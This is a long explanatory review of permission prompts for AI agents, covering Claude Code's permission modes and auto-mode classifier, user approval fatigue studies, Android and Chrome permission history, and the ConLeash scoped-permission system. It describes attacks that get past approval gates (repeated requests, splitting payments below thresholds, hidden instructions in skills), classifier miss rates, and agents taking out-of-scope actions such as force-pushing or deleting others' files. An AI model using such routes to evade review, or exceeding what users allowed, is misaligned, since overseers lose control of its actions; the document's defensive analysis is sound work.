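Kodathala and colleagues use "effect" for the precise action that the agent requests, including its arguments. This is nearly everything the user needs to know about an email or a payment, but for `npm run build` it is only the command. Their standard form has no field for the contents of the scripts that a command will run, so the two build.js projects would produce essentially the same card. The phone's signature would prove that the user had approved that exact command, but the card would still omit the network request. To close that gap, the card would also have to show what the command is predicted or observed to do.

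An agent under an attacker's control can also send many requests in case the user approves one by mistake. The gateway limits how many requests the agent can send and locks it out after repeated refusals. Even so, this attack succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated user who made occasional errors.

The system doesn't protect actions that the policy allows without a prompt. In one scripted attack, the agent split a large payment into parts too small to require approval. This worked every time, but a limit on the total stopped it.

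Using a separate phone made no measurable difference compared with a trustworthy card on the agent's own computer. However, none of the experiments let the attacker alter that computer's display, which is when a separate phone should help most.

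## Why Claude Code asks users less often

A clearer prompt helps only if users read it. By default, Claude Code used to prompt users before every file write and shell command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes. Since August 2026, most individual and team plans have defaulted to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how people answered the old prompts. It also sells models meant to work unattended for hours, so it has an interest in reducing interruptions.

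### What each mode asks about

Claude Code has six permission modes. Anthropic describes them roughly as follows:

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading, and a fixed list of read-only commands | Claude Code asks the user |
| acceptEdits | The same, plus edits, moves and deletions in the working folder | Claude Code asks the user |
| Plan | Reading and exploring | Claude cannot edit until the user approves a written plan |
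| Auto | Reading, and edits in the working folder | A second model allows or blocks most of them |
| dontAsk | Reading, and whatever the user approved in advance | Claude Code refuses them |
| bypassPermissions | Almost everything | A few, such as deleting the home folder, still cause a prompt |

Rules that forbid an action apply in every mode, including the last.

In Manual mode, refusing takes more effort than approving. Claude continues working after an approval, but a refusal without a comment ends its turn, and the user then has to give it new directions. To keep Claude working after a refusal, the user has to write a comment for it to use as guidance.

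When a user chooses "Don't ask again" for a chain of commands, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval, up to five. According to Anthropic, the option appears only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow. Rules that users write by hand have no such safeguard. For example, a rule for `git * main`, which appears to cover only one branch of a project, also allows an option that makes git run any program named in the command. Claude Code warns about such rules at startup.

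### How people respond to the prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes much of this to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention when they have to approve many mostly harmless actions.

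The approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue. If 97 of 100 prompts are for harmless commands, even a perfectly careful user would approve 97. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably involve safe, routine commands. The rise from 93% to 97% doesn't show that people became more careless either, because the models changed in those months and some users had moved to auto mode.

Many users take steps to avoid the prompts. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began in bypassPermissions mode. Almost half of active command-line users (49.5%) had written a rule by hand to allow some shell commands, and 62% had used bypassPermissions or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command.

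Many of the handwritten rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% had a rule allowing any shell command and another 43% had one allowing any program in a language such as Python, which has much the same effect. It does not make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are percentages of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one; otherwise, about half did.

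Practitioners describe the same habits. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% said they skim permission requests, 20.6% approve by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. The researchers suspect that the last figure is too low because it is self-reported. One interviewee said that checking defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring".

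Some of these people were also rushing to meet deadlines, and they would still be rushing if they saw fewer prompts. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, although storing approvals does exactly that. The participants were volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts and social media, so the percentages may not hold for programmers in general.

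Careless approval has also contributed to real damage. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm and the rest demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. They judged that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without review, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). One prompt showed only `python3 setup.py`, which, like `npm run build`, doesn't show what the command will do.

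The researchers conclude that too many uninformative prompts lead people to allow everything. The reports support this explanation of how things went wrong, but they can't show how often prompts work, because hardly anyone files a public report when a prompt prevents an accident. The user was also not the most common factor in the reports. The model was a factor in 168 of them and the program running it in 218.

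### The same dangerous commands, judged by people and by a model

Anthropic compared the two kinds of review. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed. Anthropic also had auto mode judge the same commands.

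The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. The rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
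| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers as a second check after auto mode would have stopped only six more commands, and 110 would still have gone through. A person who had not just answered a long series of prompts might have done better.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence of user fatigue in Claude Code, but fatigue is only part of the problem, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early on. If these figures carried over to ordinary work, prompting people less often would at best raise the share they block to about 17%.

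The study's results may not carry over to real work. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted files, so they may have been less careful than usual. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and that may have made them more careful. The study can't show which effect was larger. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the testers who saw one after 50 other prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

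The comparison also leaves out harmless commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 1,053 out of 1,053. Auto mode is far from blocking everything. In March it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, though that was a different test of an earlier version.

People did much better in Yan's simulated-day experiment, where those who answered a prompt for every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions. The prompts were in plain language, more than a third of them deserved a refusal, and there were fewer of them than in many coding sessions. Any of these differences could explain the better result. Anthropic's 13.6% is therefore not a general measure of how well people review agents, though its conditions (technical commands and rare dangers) are closer to a programmer's day.

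Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This agrees with the experiment but would be weak evidence on its own, because users chose their own modes, those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

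### How automatic review works

In auto mode, an action goes through the following steps until one of them settles it:

1. Claude Code checks the user's saved rules. It ignores any that are broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as a rule for all Python commands, until the user leaves auto mode.
2. It allows reading and most edits in the working folder.
3. It sends most other actions to a classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks them.
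4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

In March, Anthropic described the classifier as working in two stages. The first decides quickly, without written reasoning, and leans towards blocking. The second reasons through only the actions the first flags. On the employees' tool calls, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for both stages together.

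The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the tools' results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that Claude could not cause a bad decision by, for example, asserting that the user had already agreed. It removed the results because hostile text from files and web pages usually enters through them. A separate check scans the results before Claude reads them and adds a warning if they appear to contain an attempt to take control of Claude.

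By default, the classifier blocks actions such as downloading and running code, sending sensitive data to outside addresses, and force-pushing, which can overwrite a project's shared history. A user can lift many of these blocks in conversation, but the permission must be specific. "You can force-push" is not enough because it doesn't name the branch. The classifier also blocks actions the user prohibits in conversation, for example by saying "don't push", but Claude Code may lose these instructions when it shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a saved rule for anything that must never happen.

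Anthropic first released auto mode as a research preview on its Team plan. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had set a different default. Since version 2.1.283 it has been the built-in default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and in Microsoft's VS Code editor. Sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law still start in Manual mode.

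### What the reviewer lets through

The March account includes a test on 52 real actions where Claude went too far while trying to help. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The full classifier missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

The first stage alone missed only 6.6%, so the second stage cleared some dangerous actions that the first had correctly stopped. In exchange, people were interrupted less.

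In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might have taken "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to a project) as permission to force-push, or treated approval of a similar earlier action as approval of the new one. Stored approvals can fail in the same way when they are applied to actions the user didn't agree to.

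Anthropic wrote that auto mode is a large improvement for people who had turned prompts off but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully check every action. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The argument for making auto mode the default therefore depends on how few users check carefully, which the study with 1,053 testers was meant to establish.

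The classifier has improved since March. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic cases, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had shared some of those attacks with Anthropic, but on a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version also caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed. These figures don't show whether the 17% has fallen, because Apollo built its attacks to defeat the classifier, while the 52 cases came from ordinary work.

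Automatic review misses much the same things in plug-ins as a prompt does. If Claude writes a script and then runs it, the classifier can judge the script, because writing it was a tool call. The classifier has no such record of a script that came with a skill. It would presumably have had no more information about Cherny's altered GIF skill than the user did. The hooks in a bundle run without a tool call from the model, so the classifier would apparently have nothing to review.

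Claude Code's optional sandbox would help more in the GIF case because, by default, commands inside it can reach only addresses that Claude has named and the classifier has approved.

### Whether a model can tell what the user wanted

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that people must stay involved in these decisions. They reviewed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 paused mid-task to ask for the user's approval. None used a model to check actions against the user's request, and they wrote that no deployed system trusted a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe.

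That is no longer true of ordinary commands in Claude Code, and even in April it did not account for the research preview of auto mode. OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code now offer automatic review too. People still set the outer limits through saved rules and the prompts that return after repeated blocks, but the classifier's approval is now enough for many actions.

Wang and colleagues also give reasons for their position that don't depend on which products companies sold in April. One is that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the reviewing model in the same way. To counter this, Anthropic withholds tool results from the classifier. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no hidden instruction succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models without any review, so there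 were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to prevent.

Another reason is that requests can leave out limits that even a better model cannot recover. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) supports this with independent tests of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 system-maintenance tasks from a benchmark that deliberately leaves the limits of each request unclear. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files.

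Claude Code's reviewer allowed 13 of 24 actions outside the permitted scope and blocked 19 of 52 that were within it. When the researchers submitted the same 24 actions twice more, the reviewer allowed 10 and then 16, so its decisions were not very consistent. Codex allowed 78 of 84 and Qwen Code 28 of 35.

Many of these were not mistakes in any ordinary sense. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output. A careful stranger would have missed them too. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which targets the agent could change, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

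| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions allowed, original request | The same, with limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | The same, with limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stronger reviewing models did not help Codex or Qwen Code with the original requests. In 384 new runs with the limits stated, the agents no longer proposed any out-of-scope actions, so the reviewers had none to catch.

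Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from the answer key, which made them complete and correct. Real users would forget some limits and get others wrong. Still, the result shows that users can contribute knowledge a reviewing model lacks, such as whose files the agent may delete. They know this even when they are too tired to read the fortieth prompt, and a single question at the start of the task could have elicited it. Auto mode makes such a question somewhat less likely, because it encourages Claude to keep going without stopping to ask for clarification.

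### Fewer and larger questions

In plan mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve a whole plan before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, and takes this as a sign that they review plans more closely.

That is plausible, but the two percentages measure different things. The button for rejecting a plan is labelled "No, keep planning", and the user can then explain what to change. Someone may press it simply because they prefer a different design. Plans may also need correction more often than single commands. The 39% shows that people engage with plans, but not that they would notice a harmful step in one. A plan doesn't settle every later action, so Claude Code still needs a way to review the commands that follow. The first option for approving a plan switches the session to auto mode.

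Fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. For one group in Yan's study, a model automatically approved eight of the 18 actions, and participants answered prompts about the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the request. They blocked 53.9% of these excessive actions, slightly less than the 59.6% blocked by the group that answered all 18 prompts. The session may have been too short for fatigue to matter, in which case reducing the number of prompts would have helped little.

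A sandbox can also replace many prompts by letting commands run freely within fixed limits. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Anthropic says a sandbox takes work to maintain because each new capability needs its own configuration.

YoloFS, a system by Zhong and colleagues, holds back all changes to the user's files until the user reviews them together at the end of the task and accepts them. It interrupts the task only for access that it can't undo, such as reading a private key. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and interrupted the user less often. In another 11 tasks, a command had a hidden destructive effect. The agents noticed and reversed it in eight, and in the other three the change was still awaiting the user's decision.

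Many practitioners already work this way. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 52.3% said they check the result once the agent has finished. But a long list of changes can also be tiring, and 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skip reading the agent's reasoning because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

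## How phones and browsers moved away from one-time permission

Software designers worried about approval fatigue long before coding agents existed. Early versions of Android asked users to approve all of an app's permissions when they installed it, because Google expected people who saw frequent prompts to start answering "OK" to all of them. Google has since replaced much of that design, and researchers have measured how users behaved under the old and new versions.

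### One list before installation

The developer of an early Android app listed the permissions it needed, such as reading the contacts or sending text messages, in a file that came with the app. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions. Just before installing the app, the user saw its list and could accept everything or cancel. Android then kept the app from using protected functions it hadn't declared. In the notation used earlier for skills, *A* − *D* was close to empty for those functions, although the protection had gaps. For example, any app could open the photo library without permission.

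Android had the enforced declaration of permissions that skills lack. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, tested whether people noticed and understood it. They surveyed 308 Android users online, then interviewed another 25 and watched them install an app on their own phones. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Of 24 people in the laboratory, 4 looked at the list. Ten didn't look but knew about it, and three of those said they used to read permissions but had stopped. The other ten had never noticed that the page listed permissions.

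Users also understood permissions poorly. Of the 302 people who answered three multiple-choice questions about them, eight got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, and about half of the answers were at least partly right. But on a simpler question, whether a particular app on their phone could send text messages without their knowledge, only 9 of 25 laboratory participants answered correctly.

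The design of the list caused some of these mistakes. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card (27) as knew it let the app place calls (30). People also had trouble with permissions that weren't on the list. To conclude that an app can't send texts, a user has to know that Android has a separate permission for texts and that the app didn't ask for it.

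Felt and colleagues did not consider the list a complete failure. Five of the 25 laboratory participants paid at least occasional attention to permissions and understood them fairly well, and such people could warn others in reviews. Most users, though, had a consent gap because they did not read or did not understand *D*. Skills could have the same gap even if their declarations were complete and enforced.

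### What apps did with their permissions

*Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) reports a study in which 36 people spent a week using phones that logged every time an app used a protected function. The phones recorded 27 million uses, 60% of them while the screen was off. In three quarters of all uses, the user had no sign that the app was running.

Afterwards the researchers showed each participant screenshots taken when an app used a sensitive permission, and asked whether they would have blocked it. Thirty of the 36 said they would have blocked at least one request. Participants would have blocked 149 of the 423 requests (35%), most often because they thought the app didn't need the data. "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am," one said. They would have blocked 29% of requests from apps they could see and 43% from apps in the background.

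Participants could refuse without breaking any app, because the week was over. In earlier research that Wijesekera and colleagues cite, a system that withheld data from apps or gave them fake data broke functions in a third of the apps tested. The 35% is therefore probably higher than the share people would have refused while using their phones.

Asking the user every time was impossible because apps obtained sensitive data 5,111 times a day on the average phone, or about once every 17 seconds. The researchers also doubted that asking only the first time would be enough, since a user might approve a request that made sense at that moment and not expect the app to keep accessing the data in the background.

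### A question at the moment of use

iPhones already asked for permission at first use, and Google adopted the same approach with Android 6 in 2015. Lake (2015) explains in *Building better apps with Runtime Permissions* that users no longer had to accept a list of permissions before installing an app. Instead, the app requested each sensitive permission while running, Android showed the dialog, and the user could later withdraw the permission in the settings. At first, this applied only to apps built for the new version.

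Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, estimated how much it helps to ask at first use instead of at installation. Over about a month, the phones of 131 people occasionally asked whether they would have allowed something an app had just done. Approval at installation matched their answers 25% of the time, and a question at first use matched them 84% of the time. The size of this improvement is less certain than its direction. The phones ran Android 5.1, which didn't yet ask at first use, so the researchers calculated the 84% from people's answers instead of observing it. They had also concluded from their earlier data that first-use questions fail people more than half the time.

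The mismatches arise because one approval also covers later uses with a different purpose. A user may let an app read their location to find a nearby shop, and the app can then use the same permission for advertising. Stored approvals in coding agents have the same weakness.

To reduce these mismatches, the researchers trained a classifier on each user's earlier answers and on circumstances such as whether the app was visible. It allowed or refused a request when it was confident and asked the user when it wasn't. Its decisions matched people's answers 96.8% of the time according to the paper's abstract, or 95% according to the introduction. Claude Code's auto mode uses a similar idea but doesn't rely on a record of each user's earlier refusals.

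### How people answered the new questions

In two field studies, Android users refused about one in six permission requests. The 157 participants in *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) refused 16% of requests over six weeks. The 1,719 participants in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) came from ten countries and regions and refused 16.7% of about 36,000 requests on their own phones over 30 days each.

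Anthropic reports that Claude Code users refused 3% to 7% of prompts. Phone users see far fewer prompts, and refusing one usually disables a single feature, whereas refusing a coding agent's command can halt the task. The difference in refusal rates therefore doesn't mean that phone users are more careful.

Cao and colleagues also compared refusals under different conditions:

| Condition | Requests refused |
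|---|---|
| User expected the request when it appeared | 12.2% |
| User did not expect it | 26.9% |
| App gave an explanation beforehand | 7.1% |
| App gave no explanation | 15.4% |

The difference between expected and unexpected requests suggests that people use what they know about an app to judge its requests. The difference may be somewhat exaggerated, because people answered the survey question after deciding, and those who had just refused a request may have been more likely to call it unexpected.

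Users refused permission less often when apps explained their requests, but this doesn't mean they made better decisions. The app's developer writes the explanation, and earlier research that Cao and colleagues cite found that many explanations in Android apps stated the wrong purpose. An agent prompt that shows a plug-in author's reasons could likewise lead users to approve more requests, both good and bad.

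### Permissions that end

In their study, Cao and colleagues asked users after each approval whether they would have preferred to grant the permission only temporarily. Users said yes for 24% of approvals, and more often when they felt uncomfortable about granting it. Android 10 had already introduced the option to share location only while using an app. *11 Weeks of Android* (D'Silva, Kamath and colleagues, 2020) reports that people chose that option more than half the time.

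Android 11 added one-time grants in 2020. When an app requests the camera, microphone or location, the user can choose "Only this time", according to Google's Android Developers site. The app can ask again the next time the person uses it.

The same version began removing permissions from unused apps. D'Silva and colleagues explain that most people install more than 60 apps but regularly use only a third of them, so about 40 apps could be holding permissions they don't need. If the user doesn't open an app for a few months, Android withdraws the sensitive permissions they had granted and notifies them. The app has to request those permissions again if the user returns to it.

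In December 2021, Google began extending permission auto-reset to phones running Android 6 to 10 (Visontay and Jiang, 2021, *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices*). By default, the reset covers only apps built for Android 11 or later, though users can turn it on for older apps. Permissions fixed by company policy are exempt. An app that works mainly in the background can ask the user to turn the reset off, and an agent that updates a report every night would need a similar exception.

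The best evidence that the reset suits users is indirect. In *I do (not) need that Feature!* (2024), Prange, Knierim and colleagues monitored the phones of 132 people for two weeks. Participants mostly withdrew permissions from apps they rarely used, or permissions an app could do without, and they often withdrew several in a short time. The automatic reset makes some of these withdrawals for people who never open the settings. The researchers note that some of the changes they logged may have been Android's own resets rather than users' decisions.

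### Updates that add permissions

Android 6 also relaxed a safeguard. Previously, an update that needed new permissions had to wait until the user accepted them. Lake presents the end of this delay as an advantage, because the app can request a new permission when it needs it.

Android sorts permissions into groups, and once a user has granted an app one permission, an update can add others from the same group without a prompt. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) gives the example of an app that reads text messages to find login codes. If an update adds the permission to send messages, Android grants it silently because both permissions belong to the SMS group. Google grouped permissions to reduce the number of prompts.

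Akanji and colleagues compared successive versions of 2,244,575 apps and found that 17% had added a permission in a group they already used. They then built test apps for each of the nine permission groups, and Android 16 silently granted the added permission every time. The 17% is based on the permissions apps declared, not on what users had granted. For 23% of the apps that added permissions, the two versions came from different app stores, so one may never have replaced the other on anyone's phone.

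The researchers wrote an app that notifies the user when an update adds such a permission. On one phone with 214 apps, it produced 23 notices in 96 days, about seven a month. Approvals tied to a single version would prompt users more often, because users would also have to approve updates that change an app's code but not its permissions. The app gives no notice of those updates, so it would miss an attacker who needs no new permission.

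### Chrome's rules and the Cyberhaven update

Chrome still requires users to approve some new permissions when an extension is updated, a safeguard that Android relaxed. A Chrome extension, a small program that adds features to the browser, declares its permissions in a manifest file, including which websites it can read or change. Chrome installs updates automatically, but if a new version needs permissions that call for a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts them.

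Chrome's current extension format, Manifest V3, also bars extensions from running code hosted elsewhere. The package a developer submits to the Chrome Web Store must include all the code the extension runs, so reviewers can examine the same code that users will run. The extension may still download data, such as a list of settings. An equivalent rule for skills, if a runtime enforced it, would have stopped Cherny's GIF skill from fetching the ransomware.

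Neither rule helped the roughly 400,000 users of Cyberhaven's Chrome extension, which protects business data. On 24 December 2024, a Cyberhaven employee followed a link in a phishing email and authorised an outside application to manage the company's Chrome extensions. That one-time approval, given by someone other than the extension's users, let the attacker publish an altered version. It passed Google's review, and browsers began to install it automatically on 25 December. The altered version collected login cookies, the small files that keep a person signed in to a website, and mainly targeted Facebook advertising accounts.

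The extension already needed broad access to the websites people visited to do its normal job, so the attacker could steal cookies without triggering a new permission request. The malicious code was inside the package, as the format requires. The attacker's server supplied only the instructions about which sites to target, and Chrome's rule treats those as data.

If approval had applied only to a specific version, users would have been prompted about Cyberhaven's altered update, but few could have told it from the many updates before it. Automatic updates helped with the recovery. Cyberhaven removed the altered version within an hour of discovering it, about a day after its release, and browsers then installed a clean one. Skills generally lack this form of recall.

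### Fixed functions and free choice of commands

Android can enforce its permissions because an app has to go through Android to reach protected data. To read the user's contacts, for example, the app calls a particular function, and Android checks the permission before returning anything. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents could work similarly. It compares an agent's tools to system calls, the fixed set of requests an ordinary program makes to the operating system to do things like open a file or use the network.

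In an operating system, nearly every attempt to read a stored file goes through the same call, with arguments of a known form. But an agent may read the file with any of several tools, and Pirch and colleagues point out that a malicious skill could replace a trusted tool with its own version. The shell, a tool that runs typed commands, is the extreme case, because a single command can read the contacts, delete a folder or start a program that does both. A prompt asking whether an agent may use the shell would look like an Android dialog but grant almost everything in *A*.

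A sandbox can limit a command's file access because the operating system still handles each access when the command runs. But Android gives every app a separate identity, so it can match each request to an app. A script from a skill on a laptop usually runs under the user's own account, so the operating system can match its file requests only to that account.

Instructions written in prose are even harder to tie to a permission. Pirch and colleagues stress that the model chooses the tool calls at runtime, so the same skill can lead to different actions depending on the model, the task and the other text in the context. They tested OpenClaw and three similar agents, and all four put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context. If a model reads a skill, an email and a web page and then makes a tool call to send a file, the runtime can't reliably determine which of the three led to the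 call, so it can't determine whose permission to check. The researchers left out coding agents, which they consider more tightly controlled, but coding agents also read skills and web pages into one context.

Even on phones, separate identities don't fully contain data. Akanji and colleagues found 307 pairs of apps from different developers in which one app could obtain sensitive data through the other without a prompt to the user. They tested 39 pairs on Android 16 and retrieved the data every time. Phone apps have to be deliberately connected for this to happen, but an agent's skills are connected by default through their shared context. A skill with permission to read email and another with permission to post messages could therefore together send out a private email, even though neither has both permissions.

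Declared permissions can still set an outer limit on what a skill does. Pirch and colleagues note that a weather skill has no reason to read private email, whatever commands the model issues. They propose that skills declare what they need and that the runtime check each tool call against that declaration. Some agent systems have begun to copy Android's permission prompt, and the researchers expect it to lead to the same approval fatigue and overly broad grants as on phones.

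Removing unused permissions should be easier to copy, because a runtime needs only a record of when each plug-in was last used. An image converter installed for one set of holiday photographs would lose its access after a few months. But a phone app usually counts as used because a person opened it, whereas an agent selects skills itself. A skill with a description broad enough to match many requests could stay in use indefinitely without the user noticing. The runtime could count only the times a user asks for a skill by name, but this would also cut off useful skills that the model had been choosing correctly.

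Chrome's ban on outside code would only partly work for agents, because it depends on a clear line between code and data. A browser doesn't execute a downloaded list of settings, although code already in the extension may act on it. An agent can follow instructions in any text it reads. The web page behind AIR's test skill would have counted as data under Chrome's rule, but agents followed the page's instructions to download and run a script. A runtime can block the script, but if it also blocked all outside text, the agent couldn't look up how to use the tool it had been asked to install.

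## Permissions limited by file, recipient and effect

Like Android, an MCP server offers a fixed set of functions. A file server may have one tool for searching and another for deleting, and the runtime can check which tool the model calls and the details it supplies, such as the folder to search. Most saved approvals apply to the tool regardless of those details. If a user chooses "always allow" when the agent tries to search a sales folder, the agent can later search any other folder the server can reach without another approval.

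Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, propose narrower approvals. Their program, ConLeash, sits between the agent and its MCP servers and lets the user approve, for example, later searches in one folder only. This is a scoped permission, meaning one limited to named files, recipients, effects or a period of time.

### Limits that users can already set

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users can limit its built-in tools with rules that, for example, allow edits only in a project's docs folder or fetch pages only from one website. For MCP tools, an allow rule can name a server, a tool or a group of similarly named tools, but not a folder or a recipient. A rule that allows an email server's sending tool therefore covers every address and attachment.

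Anthropic doesn't let allow rules match a single detail of a call, because one acceptable value doesn't make the whole call safe. For example, an email to a colleague can still carry the wrong attachment. ConLeash deals with this by checking several properties of a call together.

Programmers seem to want limits of this kind. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 81.3% said they were more likely to grant a request when its scope was clearly bounded. Narrower stored approvals also let far fewer attacks through in the tests by Zhang, Wang and colleagues.

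### Four labels for each call

ConLeash describes every call with four labels:

| Label | What it records | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| *l*ᵢ | Where the input comes from | One file, a folder, the computer, the agent's context, the internal network, the internet |
| *l*ₒ | Where the output goes | The same six |
| τ | How sensitive the data is | Untainted, tainted |
| *E* | What the call does | Read, write, delete, run code, start another process |

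Data is tainted if it comes from a place the user has marked as sensitive or from an earlier step that used tainted data. Reading the Linux password file, for example, gives ⟨computer, context, tainted, {read}⟩.

The values have an order. One file falls within a folder, and a folder falls within the computer. The internal network falls within the internet, while the agent's context is comparable only with itself. For sensitivity and effects, a smaller set falls within a larger one, so a call that only reads falls within a permission to read and write. With ⊑ for "falls within", a new call φ is inside an existing rule φ′ only if it passes on all four labels:

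φ ⊑ φ′ exactly when *l*ᵢ ⊑ *l*ᵢ′, *l*ₒ ⊑ *l*ₒ′, τ ⊑ τ′ and *E* ⊑ *E*′

Some of this ordering is debatable. For example, someone who lets an agent read pages from the internet has probably not thought about their employer's internal servers, but under these labels the permission also covers those servers.

ConLeash follows the most specific rule that covers a new call, so a narrow allow rule can make an exception to a broader block. If no rule covers the call, or if the most specific rules disagree, it asks the user. But users can also write fixed rules, in plain language, that no later approval can override. In Claude Code, a matching block overrides every allow rule, however specific, though users can write certain exceptions for files into the list of blocks.

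### From the sales folder to the private files

In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to answer a customer's question about a product. The user first sets a fixed rule, "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients". When the agent wants to email a brochure, ConLeash asks which files it may attach and to whom it may write. The agent then wants to search /project/sales/ for prices. No rule covers this yet, so ConLeash asks again, and the user allows searches in that folder. The answer becomes a rule:

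Allow ⟨folder, context, untainted, {read}⟩ in /project/sales/

The researchers also write out a fixed rule much like the user's, except that it protects sensitive files instead of files outside the project:

Block ⟨computer, internet, tainted, {write}⟩

With these two rules, the checks come out as follows:

| Call | Labels | Inside the approval? | Inside the block? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
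| Another search in the sales folder | ⟨folder, context, untainted, {read}⟩ | Yes, on all four labels | No | Runs without a question |
| Search of /home/ | ⟨computer, context, untainted, {read}⟩ | No, the computer is wider than the folder | No, nothing goes to the internet | ConLeash asks |
| Email with private files | ⟨computer, internet, tainted, {write}⟩ | No | Yes, on all four labels | ConLeash refuses |

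The search of the home directory fails on only one label, but that is enough to trigger a question to the user. Suppose the user says yes. The agent finds private files there, compresses them into an archive and tries to email it. The archive has a new name and format, but ConLeash passes the tainted label on from the files to the archive. It then blocks the email without asking, even if the user has allowed both the search and the email tool. The brochure is untainted, so the same rule would not have blocked it.

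The four labels would be the same for a search of /project/secrets/ and a search of /project/sales/, because both are folders. ConLeash therefore stores the path with the approval and checks it too.

The user also chooses how wide each approval is. For a file called utils.py, the options might be that file, everything in its folder, or everything in the folder above. A user who has separately allowed two files in one folder can replace both rules with a single rule for the folder. The user then sees fewer prompts, but the agent can read files in that folder that no prompt has named.

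### How reliably ConLeash finds a boundary

To test the program, Li, Khabra and colleagues built a set of 984 task sequences with 3,538 tool calls, based on 13 real MCP servers. A language model wrote the sequences and the researchers reviewed them. In 203 sequences every call stays within what the user has approved, in 640 a later call goes beyond it, and in 141 a call breaks a fixed rule.

ConLeash allowed 98.3% of the harmless calls without asking the user and caught 99.4% of the escalations. It caught all 1,440 calls that went beyond an earlier approval. The escalations it missed were violations of fixed rules, of which it stopped 341 of 356. It could not enforce the rule "never add external attendees to calendar events" because its labels don't distinguish a company's own email addresses from others.

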